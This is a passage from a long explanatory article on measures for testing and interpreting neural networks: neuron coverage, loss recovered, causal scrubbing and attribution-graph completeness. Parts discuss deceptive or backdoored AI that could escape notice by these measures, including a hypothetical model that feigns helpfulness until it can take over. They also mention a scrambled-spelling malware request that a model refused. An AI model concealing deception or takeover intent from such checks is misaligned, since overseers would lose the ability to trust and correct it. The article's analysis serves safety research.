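Sign-sign coverage also does not guarantee that the earlier neuron caused the change. In Sun and colleagues' example of the criterion, one neuron's output drops from 0.4 to 0 between two tests, and the total of a neuron in the next layer drops from 0.8 to −14. The pair counts as covered because the other neurons in the first one's layer keep their signs. But one of those neurons rises from 0 to 2, and its connection has a weight of −7, which accounts for the whole −14. Without that rise, the later neuron's total would have been exactly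 0 and its sign would not have changed. This cannot happen in unique-cause MC/DC because a condition that stays true has not changed, while a neuron that keeps its sign can still change a great deal.

### Do the measures help to find faults?

Most researchers who test these measures count adversarial examples as faults. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a different answer.

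Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small networks that read handwritten digits. The tests covered between 86.7% and 100% of the neuron pairs, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. The researchers took these results as evidence that the criterion is useful. But their method looked for the smallest change to each image that would cover a pair, so it was already searching among the small changes that produce adversarial examples.

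*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises a similar objection to the early results as a whole. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space these criteria define, while natural inputs were sparse. It concludes that the earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from high coverage.

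Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment. They added higher neuron coverage as an objective to two standard methods of creating adversarial examples. They applied the modified methods to eight networks that classified digits, classified photographs or steered a car, and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each combination of network, method and one of four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative.

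Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. One experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* began with 30 images of each digit. Raising coverage by about 40% altered the images so much that the network classified 45% of them as an 8, a digit that naturally activates many neurons.

The experiment is better evidence against using neuron coverage as a target than against using it as a measurement. The modified methods had to balance two goals, fooling the network and activating more neurons. As the researchers gave more weight to coverage, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, which could mean only that the goals competed. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they found a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and do not consider neuron coverage useless.

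*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided testing with gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input to increase the network's error. The gradient-based methods were better at finding failures, and retraining on their examples made the networks more robust than retraining on coverage-guided ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study and confirmed that coverage-guided methods are less effective. However, coverage-guided testing found failures that remained after retraining on gradient-based examples, so the two approaches do not find all the same problems.

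### Newer measures and language models

Researchers proposed these early measures when they were mostly testing small image classifiers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys later measures, which count clusters of neuron outputs, combinations of neurons within a layer, or paths through several layers.

One prominent successor is Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together, without using a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that Neural Coverage lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, suppose two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. If two more tests give 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so adding tests lowers the score.

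Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the final score is 62.5. If they come last, they do not count and the score stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when they have tested enough.

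Kim and colleagues trace these problems to the absence of natural units in a network. A program has separate statements and branches to count, but a neuron's output varies continuously. Researchers can use a threshold to divide that output into countable units. The resulting coverage percentage never falls as tests are added, but it depends on where they set the threshold.

In October 2026, Ren, Song and colleagues published *Antidote or Placebo?*, which they believe is the first study of these measures on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. In one, changes such as "Htow" for "How" did not change the model's answer. In the other, similar changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the answer wrong.

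If the measures were sensitive to errors, the second set should have added noticeably more coverage than the first. The difference averaged only about 0.3 percentage points, though it was larger in some cases. In models that generate text one word or word fragment at a time, such as Llama 2, the texts that caused errors raised neuron coverage by 4.1 points at the highest threshold, compared with 1.9 for the harmless changes. At low thresholds, the original texts had already activated nearly every neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, so coverage could hardly increase.

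The study has limits that matter for larger systems. Its largest model, from 2023, had 7 billion weights. The researchers averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which could hide a strong reaction to a single word. They also left out sign-sign coverage because it would take too much computation. It requires comparing tests in pairs, and 5,000 tests make about 12.5 million pairs.

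### What defenders say

Kim and colleagues criticise Neural Coverage but argue that adversarial examples are a poor test of any coverage measure. A test suite made up entirely of unusual inputs might expose many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour. A good suite needs ordinary inputs as well, so its coverage need not rise with the number of faults it finds. This is a fair objection to the studies above, but defenders of coverage still need other evidence that it is worth measuring.

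The diversity of the test inputs is the best candidate for what neuron coverage measures. Ren and colleagues found that coverage increased with the variety of the texts in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model type, and with a more even balance of categories in 30 of 33. In a later version of their work, Sun and colleagues also cite a correlation with functional coverage, a measure of how much of the intended function the tests exercise. These results suggest that low coverage can be a sign that tests are too alike. They do not show how much coverage is enough, and developers can often check variety more easily by looking at the inputs.

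Another defence is that structural coverage should be one measure among several. A study led by a different Yan (2020) found that structural measures complement non-structural ones, such as measures of how far a test input differs from the training data. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl also recommend combining the two. They point out that structural measures are burdensome because developers retrain their networks so often.

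*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) instead tried to improve the measure by focusing on the neurons that matter most to the network's function. This responds to the complaint that neuron coverage treats all neurons alike, but it requires a reliable way to identify the important ones.

### A neuron has no requirement behind it

Better experiments would not solve the deeper problem that nobody chose what an individual neuron would respond to. In conventional software, a programmer writes a condition such as "altitude < 500" to meet a requirement.

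This makes it hard to know what to do about a gap in coverage. Usman and colleagues, some of whom work at NASA, measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on five networks, including TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line from images of the runway.

| Network | Task | Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Sign-sign coverage |
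| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 | Reading digits | 100% | 23.8% | 5.8% |
| LeNet-4 | Reading digits | 90.6% | 59.4% | 44.2% |
| LeNet-5 | Reading digits | 96.1% | 67.1% | 10.6% |
| ResNet20 | Classifying photographs | 100% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| TinyTaxiNet | Locating the runway centre line | 67.7% | 52.9% | 27.6% |

Ten thousand digit images left about 94% of LeNet-1's neuron pairs uncovered. In aircraft code, engineers would use the requirements to find the cause of each gap. No requirements exist for a pair of neurons, so engineers cannot easily tell whether the tests lack an important kind of digit or whether no realistic image would cover the pair.

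Testers who find an input that fills a coverage gap still need to know the right answer for it. Sun and colleagues assume that an input very similar to a correctly labelled one should get the same label. That is reasonable for small changes to an image, but it can only reveal that a network is too sensitive, not that it has learned the wrong rule for the original image.

Coverage can also change without any change in the network's behaviour. In the sensor example, suppose someone multiplies the weights and the constant that feed p by 10, and divides the weight from p to the output by 10. The network still gives the same output for every input. But in test 1, p rises from 4 to 40, so with an unscaled threshold of 10, it becomes covered.

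That change does not affect sign-sign coverage, but duplicating a neuron does. Suppose training had produced two identical copies of p, each with half the original weight on its connection to the output. The alarm would work as before, but neither copy could change sign alone, so no test could cover either copy's connection to the output. Aviation had a similar problem with repeated conditions, which regulators solved by accepting masking MC/DC. This worked because engineers can see from the code that a condition appears twice. In a real network, neurons may be only approximately redundant, and they are not labeled as redundant.

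Cheng and colleagues proposed that developers link individual neurons to the features that activate them, much as aviation developers trace code to requirements, and that mathematical proof of safety properties replace MC/DC. In their case study, a network with 84 inputs suggested when a car should change lanes. They proved that one version would never suggest moving left faster than 3 metres per second when another vehicle was on the left. The proof took about three hours, though the network was tiny even for its time. They had less success linking neurons to features, and reported that existing techniques made the network only partly understandable.

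### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on how developers choose data, train a model and check the result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out this approach in a concept paper centred on "learning assurance". According to the website mefby, the difficulty is that nobody can trace every decision of a learned system back to a line someone wrote.

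Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA's version is a W, with extra strokes for preparing the data, training the model, and verifying the trained model before engineers turn it into software for the aircraft. Developers must show that their data represent the system's operating conditions and that the model performs well on data it was not trained on.

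The concept paper also covers explainability, and requires developers to identify who needs explanations, such as pilots, engineers or accident investigators, and why. The amount of explanation therefore depends on its use, whereas a coverage threshold would require developers to explain a set share of the network to everyone.

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for a three-month consultation. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas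 of aviation.

The industry is writing its own standard in parallel. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* work programme schedules supporting information for June 2027, along with a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

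## Share of performance recovered as a threshold

Neuron coverage records which parts of a network the tests activated. To score an explanation, researchers instead put it in place of part of the network and measure the loss. The usual score is loss recovered:

(loss with the part removed − loss under the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − the model's own loss)

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.00. If researchers remove one part, the loss rises to 7.00, and if they replace it with the explanation, the loss is 2.05. Removing the part adds 5.00 to the loss, and using the explanation instead avoids 4.95 of that increase, so loss recovered is 99%. A score of 0% means the explanation is no better than removing the part.

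Many published scores are for sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers feed the reconstructed activations back into the model and measure the loss. A high score shows that the features carry most of the information the model needs, but someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. Other scores, such as those for attribution graphs, measure how much of the internal computation is explained, not how much performance is recovered.

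The score is also easy to raise by making the explanation bigger. Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq points out in his forum notes, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that using the network's own neurons as the features gives a perfect reconstruction but explains nothing. A threshold for loss recovered would therefore also need a limit on the complexity of the explanation.

### How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

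*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general test for explanations of how a network does something. An explanation that lists what matters implies that nothing else does, so the test changes everything else and checks whether the model still works.

Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. The third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. The test then runs as follows:

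1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
2. Work backwards from the output. D should care only whether at least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so pick another input for which that holds, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should find a number above 3 and B should not. Take A's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B's from any input whose second number is not, such as (1, 2, 6).
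4. Take C's activation from a random input. Do the same for the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.
5. Run D on this mixture, let the network finish, and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat with many random choices and average the loss.

If the explanation is right, every swap preserves the information the network uses, so the loss hardly changes. But if the network also uses the third number, the swaps scramble it and the loss rises.

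Redwood tried the method on two small transformers. One checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and the explanation covered what three of its attention heads do. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Two versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and a version that combined all their claims recovered 72%. More specific explanations permit more swaps and can be wrong in more ways, so vague explanations would pass a fixed threshold more easily.

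The other, a language model, performs induction, meaning that if "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, it predicts B. The simplest account of how it does this recovered only 35% of its performance. The share rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow along several additional paths.

A good score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that omits a part that suppresses another. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that false explanations can survive because their errors cancel out when the loss is averaged.

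A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted to having wrongly believed they knew what the percentages meant. It would have been tempting to call an explanation that scored 95% "basically correct", but it was unclear whether explanations with lower scores were mostly right or useless. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the team, still considers the measure by far the most reasonable one. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the low scores it produced had led Redwood to give up interpretability research.

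### What counts as zero

The score depends heavily on how researchers remove a part. In the first example, the loss was 2.00 for the model, 2.05 for the explanation and 7.00 after removal, so the explanation scored 99%. If a less damaging way of removing the part gave a loss of 3.00, the same explanation would score 95%, and at 2.10 it would score 50%.

Researchers can set a part's activations to zero, set them to their average, or replace them with activations from a random input. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* prefers the last method because the other two can put a network into a state it never normally enters. Those two methods can also hide a part's role. Suppose a network relies on part M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero would make it look unimportant, while giving it an activation from another input would show how much the network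 relies on it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, ask how well the model could have performed without a given part. The value that replaces the part should contain no information about the input, and the rest of the model should stay unchanged. Choosing the value that lets the rest of the model perform best gives a lower loss after removal, which makes the explanation's score stricter.

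*Dmitry's Koan* considers an extreme baseline, a model with random weights. Measured from that baseline, statistics about sequences of up to three or four words account for almost all of the improvement in loss of a Llama model with 80 billion weights. These statistics fit on a personal computer and require no training, and nobody would say they explain what Llama can do.

In causal scrubbing, 0% is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly matched with the right answers. This can be worse than the loss from ignoring the input, because the model remains confident while often being wrong. For the parenthesis checker, shuffling gives a loss of 4.30, and the explanation that scored 72% gives about 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of strings that were balanced, would have a loss of 0.57. The explanation did capture something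 about the model, and correcting the overconfidence would probably lower its loss a lot. Still, the appendix calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and recommends it only for comparing explanations.

The share of performance recovered also depends on the test data. Redwood tested its account of induction on text where induction was likely to help. That is sensible for studying induction, but the resulting 86% does not measure how much of the model's behaviour on ordinary text researchers have explained.

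Some researchers instead report variance explained, which measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, but they use different formulas for it. Suppose two activations lie at squared distances of 100 and 4 from the average, and the squared errors in reconstructing them are 10 and 2. Summing the errors and the distances before dividing gives 1 − 12/104, or 88%. Calculating a percentage for each activation (90% and 50%) and then averaging gives 70%.

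Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that two widely used software packages use the second calculation, which gives more weight to activations near the average. In one experiment, the same reconstruction scored 80% by one calculation and 72% by the other. The reconstruction sorted activations from a small language model into 4,096 groups and replaced each activation with a single representative of its group. Across two layers and two settings for the number of groups, this crude method explained 72% to 87% of the variance, so a figure in that range is weak evidence that a more elaborate set of features describes how the model works.

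### The 2023 argument about the bar

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, four people argued about how much of a model an explanation has to recover. They were Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood; Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind; and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and moderated it.

Shlegeris thought the standard might be closer to "many nines of reliability" than to 50%. Measured against a baseline model with its parts averaged out, GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already gets most of the way to GPT-4's loss. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very well by covering only what both models can do, such as basic grammar, and omitting what makes GPT-4 more capable. The dangers of future models will probably come from abilities that weaker models lack.

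Greenblatt set the threshold for large models at about 99% of performance recovered, based on a rough calculation. The calculation measured performance against a baseline model that predicts each word from simple frequencies of words or word pairs. On that scale, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance does no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. Greenblatt worried that an explanation that recovers 90% might explain only things that were never a safety concern.

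Greenblatt thought that even a complete explanation would not settle whether a model was hiding deception, because the explanation might be an enormous program whose pieces each make sense but interact in ways nobody foresees. Greenblatt therefore doubted that interpretability would ever shift the odds against hidden deception by more than a factor of ten. Finding positive evidence of deception could be much easier.

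Nanda was unconvinced that anything like 99% was necessary, and would have been notably less optimistic about the field if it were. Nanda expected models to consist of many boring heuristics that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% unachievable, but thought that explaining the important part of a behaviour might be enough. Nanda found Greenblatt's comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, but suspected that most of the safety-relevant difference comes from a few crucial cases where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from a small improvement everywhere.

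Nanda also argued that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy replacements that disturb the rest of the network. Shlegeris asked why anyone should assume this, when the explanation might be wrong. The best example Nanda could offer was an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from copying earlier words. A loose description of the head recovered 77% of its effect, and a more specific one recovered 30% to 40%. Shlegeris did not consider a description that recovered so little to be a complete explanation. They disagreed less about the most ambitious use of interpretability, which is to list all of a model's features and show that none is dangerous. Nanda agreed that this would require recovering something like 99.9% of performance.

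Habryka more modestly suggested that it would be a useful warning sign if an innocent question activated neurons associated with murder and deception, even if researchers understood little else about the model. Greenblatt replied that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would do this better. Shlegeris thought even simpler methods, such as asking the model questions, were reasonably likely to work.

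The four did not agree, partly because they had different uses in mind. Someone who wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous has to explain nearly all of it. Someone who wants only a warning sign needs a signal reliably linked to the danger, with no minimum percentage explained. Shlegeris also doubted that even the first use had a single threshold, since each additional share explained should strengthen the evidence somewhat.

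The most practical suggestion was to use a weaker model as the baseline. In Greenblatt's example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. Greenblatt expected this to be about as hard as recovering 98% on ordinary text. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, noted that with the methods of the time, an explanation of even a narrow behaviour had to include a large fraction of the model to reach 99%, but he doubted that interpretability had to reach 99% to be useful.

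### Lost training compute

Greenblatt's comparison works because early improvements in loss take little training compute and later ones take much more. A language model quickly learns which words are common, and much later learns things that help with only a few predictions. A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.5 therefore represents much more learning than a fall from 5.0 to 4.5, although both add the same amount to loss recovered.

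One can correct for this by asking how much computing power, or compute, it would take to train a model that performs as well as the explanation. Suppose no model can get its loss below 1.70, and each tenfold increase in training compute removes 30% of the loss above that floor. These numbers are illustrative, but real models follow curves of this general shape. If the model's loss is 2.00 and rises to 7.00 after removal, the two measures compare as follows.

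| Loss under the explanation | Loss recovered | Training compute for an equally good model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% of the original |
| 2.05 | 99% | 37% |
| 2.13 | 97.4% | 10% |
| 2.31 | 93.8% | 1% |
| 2.57 | 88.5% | 0.1% |

The missing 1% in the second row is equivalent to losing almost two thirds of the training compute. An explanation in the last row still scores close to 90%, but it performs like a model trained with a thousandth of the compute.

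Bushnaq applied this measure to sparse autoencoders. With one of the best available autoencoders inserted at a single layer, a model usually performed like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining how features in different layers work together requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further. The best result Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's from 2024. With OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

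Later scores are hard to compare with that one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports loss recovered of about 94% to 98%. Converting this range into compute requires the model's own loss, the loss after removal, and a curve for comparable models. On the illustrative curve above, the range would correspond to about 1% to 12% of the compute, but the true figures could be quite different.

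The study's results also suggest that more data will not close the gap. In one series, ten times as much training data raised the score only from 97.2% to 97.7%. The autoencoders with the highest scores tended to use more features at once. One that recovered 97.2% had about 1,860 features active on average. Another, trained on the same amount of data but selected differently, recovered 94.4% with about 1,370. Even 1,370 active features would be difficult for a person to follow.

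Compute is a better scale than loss recovered for judging how much of a model's ability an explanation captures, but it has drawbacks as a regulatory threshold. Finding the right curve is hard and requires a family of similarly trained smaller models. Two models with the same loss can also fail in different places, so Bushnaq recommends that researchers talk to the degraded model to find out how it is worse.

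### One token in a million

Neither scale helps with behaviour that is rare. Suppose an explanation misses something a model does on one token in a million, a token being a word or word fragment. On that token the explanation's loss is 5 units higher than it would otherwise be. The average loss rises by

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005

Removing the part in the first example reduced performance by 5.00 units, so the score falls by 0.000005 / 5.00, or 0.0001 percentage points. A score of 99% becomes 98.9999%.

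The missing 1% in that example is 0.05 units of loss, enough to contain 10,000 separate behaviours of this kind. A 99.9% threshold would still leave room for 1,000. The test data may not include the behaviour at all. If it occurs independently on each token, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no instance, in which case the score would not change by even 0.0001 points.

Software coverage counts a line of code that runs once in a million flights the same as one that runs on every flight, so a gap in testing is just as visible when the code rarely runs. Loss recovered instead weights each behaviour by how often it occurs in the data and how much it affects the loss, and neither has much to do with how dangerous the behaviour is.

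A critic of the measure took this further by imagining a superintelligent AI that behaves as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" would recover 100% of the loss on any ordinary data. The critic argued that only full recovery on all possible inputs would be enough to detect such an AI, since nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter. The objection would not apply if developers deployed the explanation in place of the AI, but today's explanations perform too poorly for that.

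Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that researchers mainly use the measure to track their progress towards understanding a model's internals. He argued that a good enough account of those internals would include the part that checks whether a takeover is possible, and that an explanation can also help flag behaviour it does not cover. The critic accepted that the measure is useful for tracking progress, and narrowed the original claim to say that the measure cannot provide guarantees.

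Developers could avoid the problem with averages by comparing the model with its explanation on each new input as it arrives and flagging large differences. The 5 units of loss that disappear in an average over a million tokens would stand out on the token where they occur, even if developers had never seen the behaviour before. But the explanation would have to be accurate on ordinary inputs, or its own errors would cause constant false alarms. The explanation would therefore need a high score for the detector to work, but that score wouldn't be evidence that the model is safe.

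Another participant in the discussion thought that an explanation which people could really understand, and which recovered 99.9% of the loss, would probably reveal deception anyway. A deceptive AI would presumably consider whether to deceive on a fair share of inputs, so the machinery it used to do this would affect the average loss. That is plausible for an AI that schemes constantly, but much less so for a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted to appear only on a particular trigger.

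Researchers who want guarantees can try to turn an explanation into a mathematical proof of a minimum level of performance, as Jason Gross discusses in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Shlegeris now favours dropping such measures of explanations and judging methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises a similar shift across the field. If interpretability has to compete with methods that treat the model as a black box and need fewer resources, the research that continues will be whatever outperforms them, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

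## Completeness scores for internal explanations

Loss recovered measures how well a model performs when an explanation replaces part of its computation, but the model could reach the same output in a different way than the explanation describes. Anthropic therefore also scores explanations by how much of the internal computation they trace. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) defines two such scores for attribution graphs, which diagram the steps a model took to produce one output token from one prompt.

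### Features, error nodes and the replacement model

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the neuron layers from a small number of active features. They then built a replacement model that uses these features instead of the neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. The largest one for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, with about 88 active.

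The replacement for the small model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a replacement that differs from the original in half of these cases is unreliable for explaining any particular answer.

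To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. At each layer and position, they calculate the difference between the features' output and the original neurons' output, and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however little the features explain, so comparing the two outputs is uninformative. It is more useful to measure how much of the output depends on the error nodes, which influence later steps but have no inputs of their own and no interpretation.

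### Both scores on a small graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Texas appear between the word "Dallas" and the answer. The table below is a much simplified version of such a graph, with invented numbers.

| Node | Direct input from features or words | Direct input from error nodes |
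| --- | --- | --- |
| "Austin" (the output) | 50% from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" | 20% |
| "Texas" | 60% from the word "Dallas" | 40% |
| "say a capital" | 90% from the word "capital" | 10% |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back through features to the words of the prompt. Here there are two such paths, one through each feature:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57

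The other 43% starts at an error node somewhere along the way.

The completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the share of direct input that does not come from error nodes, and then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1, "Texas" 0.5 and "say a capital" 0.3:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.76

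The same graph is 57% or 76% explained, depending on the score, and the gap widens as chains get longer. If features supply 80% of the input to every node, the completeness score is 80% for a chain of any length, but the replacement score falls from 64% for a chain of two steps to 41% for a chain of four.

### The published values

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They compare their method with per-layer transcoders, a simpler design in which each feature writes to only one layer.

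| Method | Completeness score | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods explain individual steps about equally well, so the large difference in replacement score probably comes from path length. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, close to the published scores.

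Shorter paths are easier to read but may not be the ones the model takes. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features keep activating more Copenhagen features, along with Denmark features that reinforce them. The cross-layer graph collapses this chain into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model uses the longer chain, their graph misrepresents it. An explanation can therefore score higher by leaving out real steps.

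A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it before reading it and count everything they remove as error. They did this, for example, with the graph for a prompt that asks the model to finish the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group".

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
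| 27 | 0.58 |

An 80% completeness requirement would exclude the 55-node graph the researchers chose to work with. They set the default by hand to keep graphs readable, and call the choice arbitrary.

### Why a high score can mislead

Both scores ignore whether an influence is positive or negative. Suppose two features contribute +5 and −4 to a node, and an error node contributes +1. The absolute values add up to 10, and the error node accounts for 1 of that, so the node counts as 90% explained. But the actual total is 2, and half of it comes from the error node.

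The graphs do not explain how attention patterns form, because they take the original model's patterns as given. Even a graph with no error nodes would have this gap. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

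The graph also describes the replacement model, so researchers have to check it against the original by changing features and observing the effects. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected replacement and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers.

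Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, and they chose the prompts, but it is arguably more informative than either score because it measures how often skilled researchers learned something. A completeness score can evidently be around 80% even when researchers learn little.

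### The hope of listing every feature

Explaining a model's behavior on single prompts cannot show that it is safe on prompts nobody has tried. Listing all of the model's features, the ambitious use of interpretability that Nanda and Shlegeris discussed, is meant to show this. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers suggested that such a list might show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, because none of its features would serve that purpose.

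Showing that a model has no dangerous features requires a complete list of its features, which is a much stronger demand than a high average score. Someone who searches nine of a house's ten rooms and finds no weapon has learned little about the tenth, especially if another person chose where to hide it. The labels must also be right, or the list could include a dangerous feature under a harmless name. Even if the list is complete and correctly labelled, harmless features might combine to do something dangerous.

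Current dictionaries are far from complete. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the one for the 18-layer model left 11.5%. Adding features reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. Ameisen and colleagues call the remaining error "dark matter" and attribute part of it to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept.

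The unexplained part is also uneven. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how it had recognized the request. Unusual inputs like this are poorly represented in the data used to train a dictionary, yet they matter most for safety. An average completeness score for ordinary text would not reveal the problem.

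### Getting the labels right

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly. Addition is a rare case where they can check these labels, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in their own labels. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detected when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for concepts like the many shades of refusal, which can't be checked this way.

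Plausibility is not a good test either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

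The size of the dictionaries makes this harder. If 99.99% of the labels on 30 million features were correct, 3,000 would still be wrong.

### A list with no natural end

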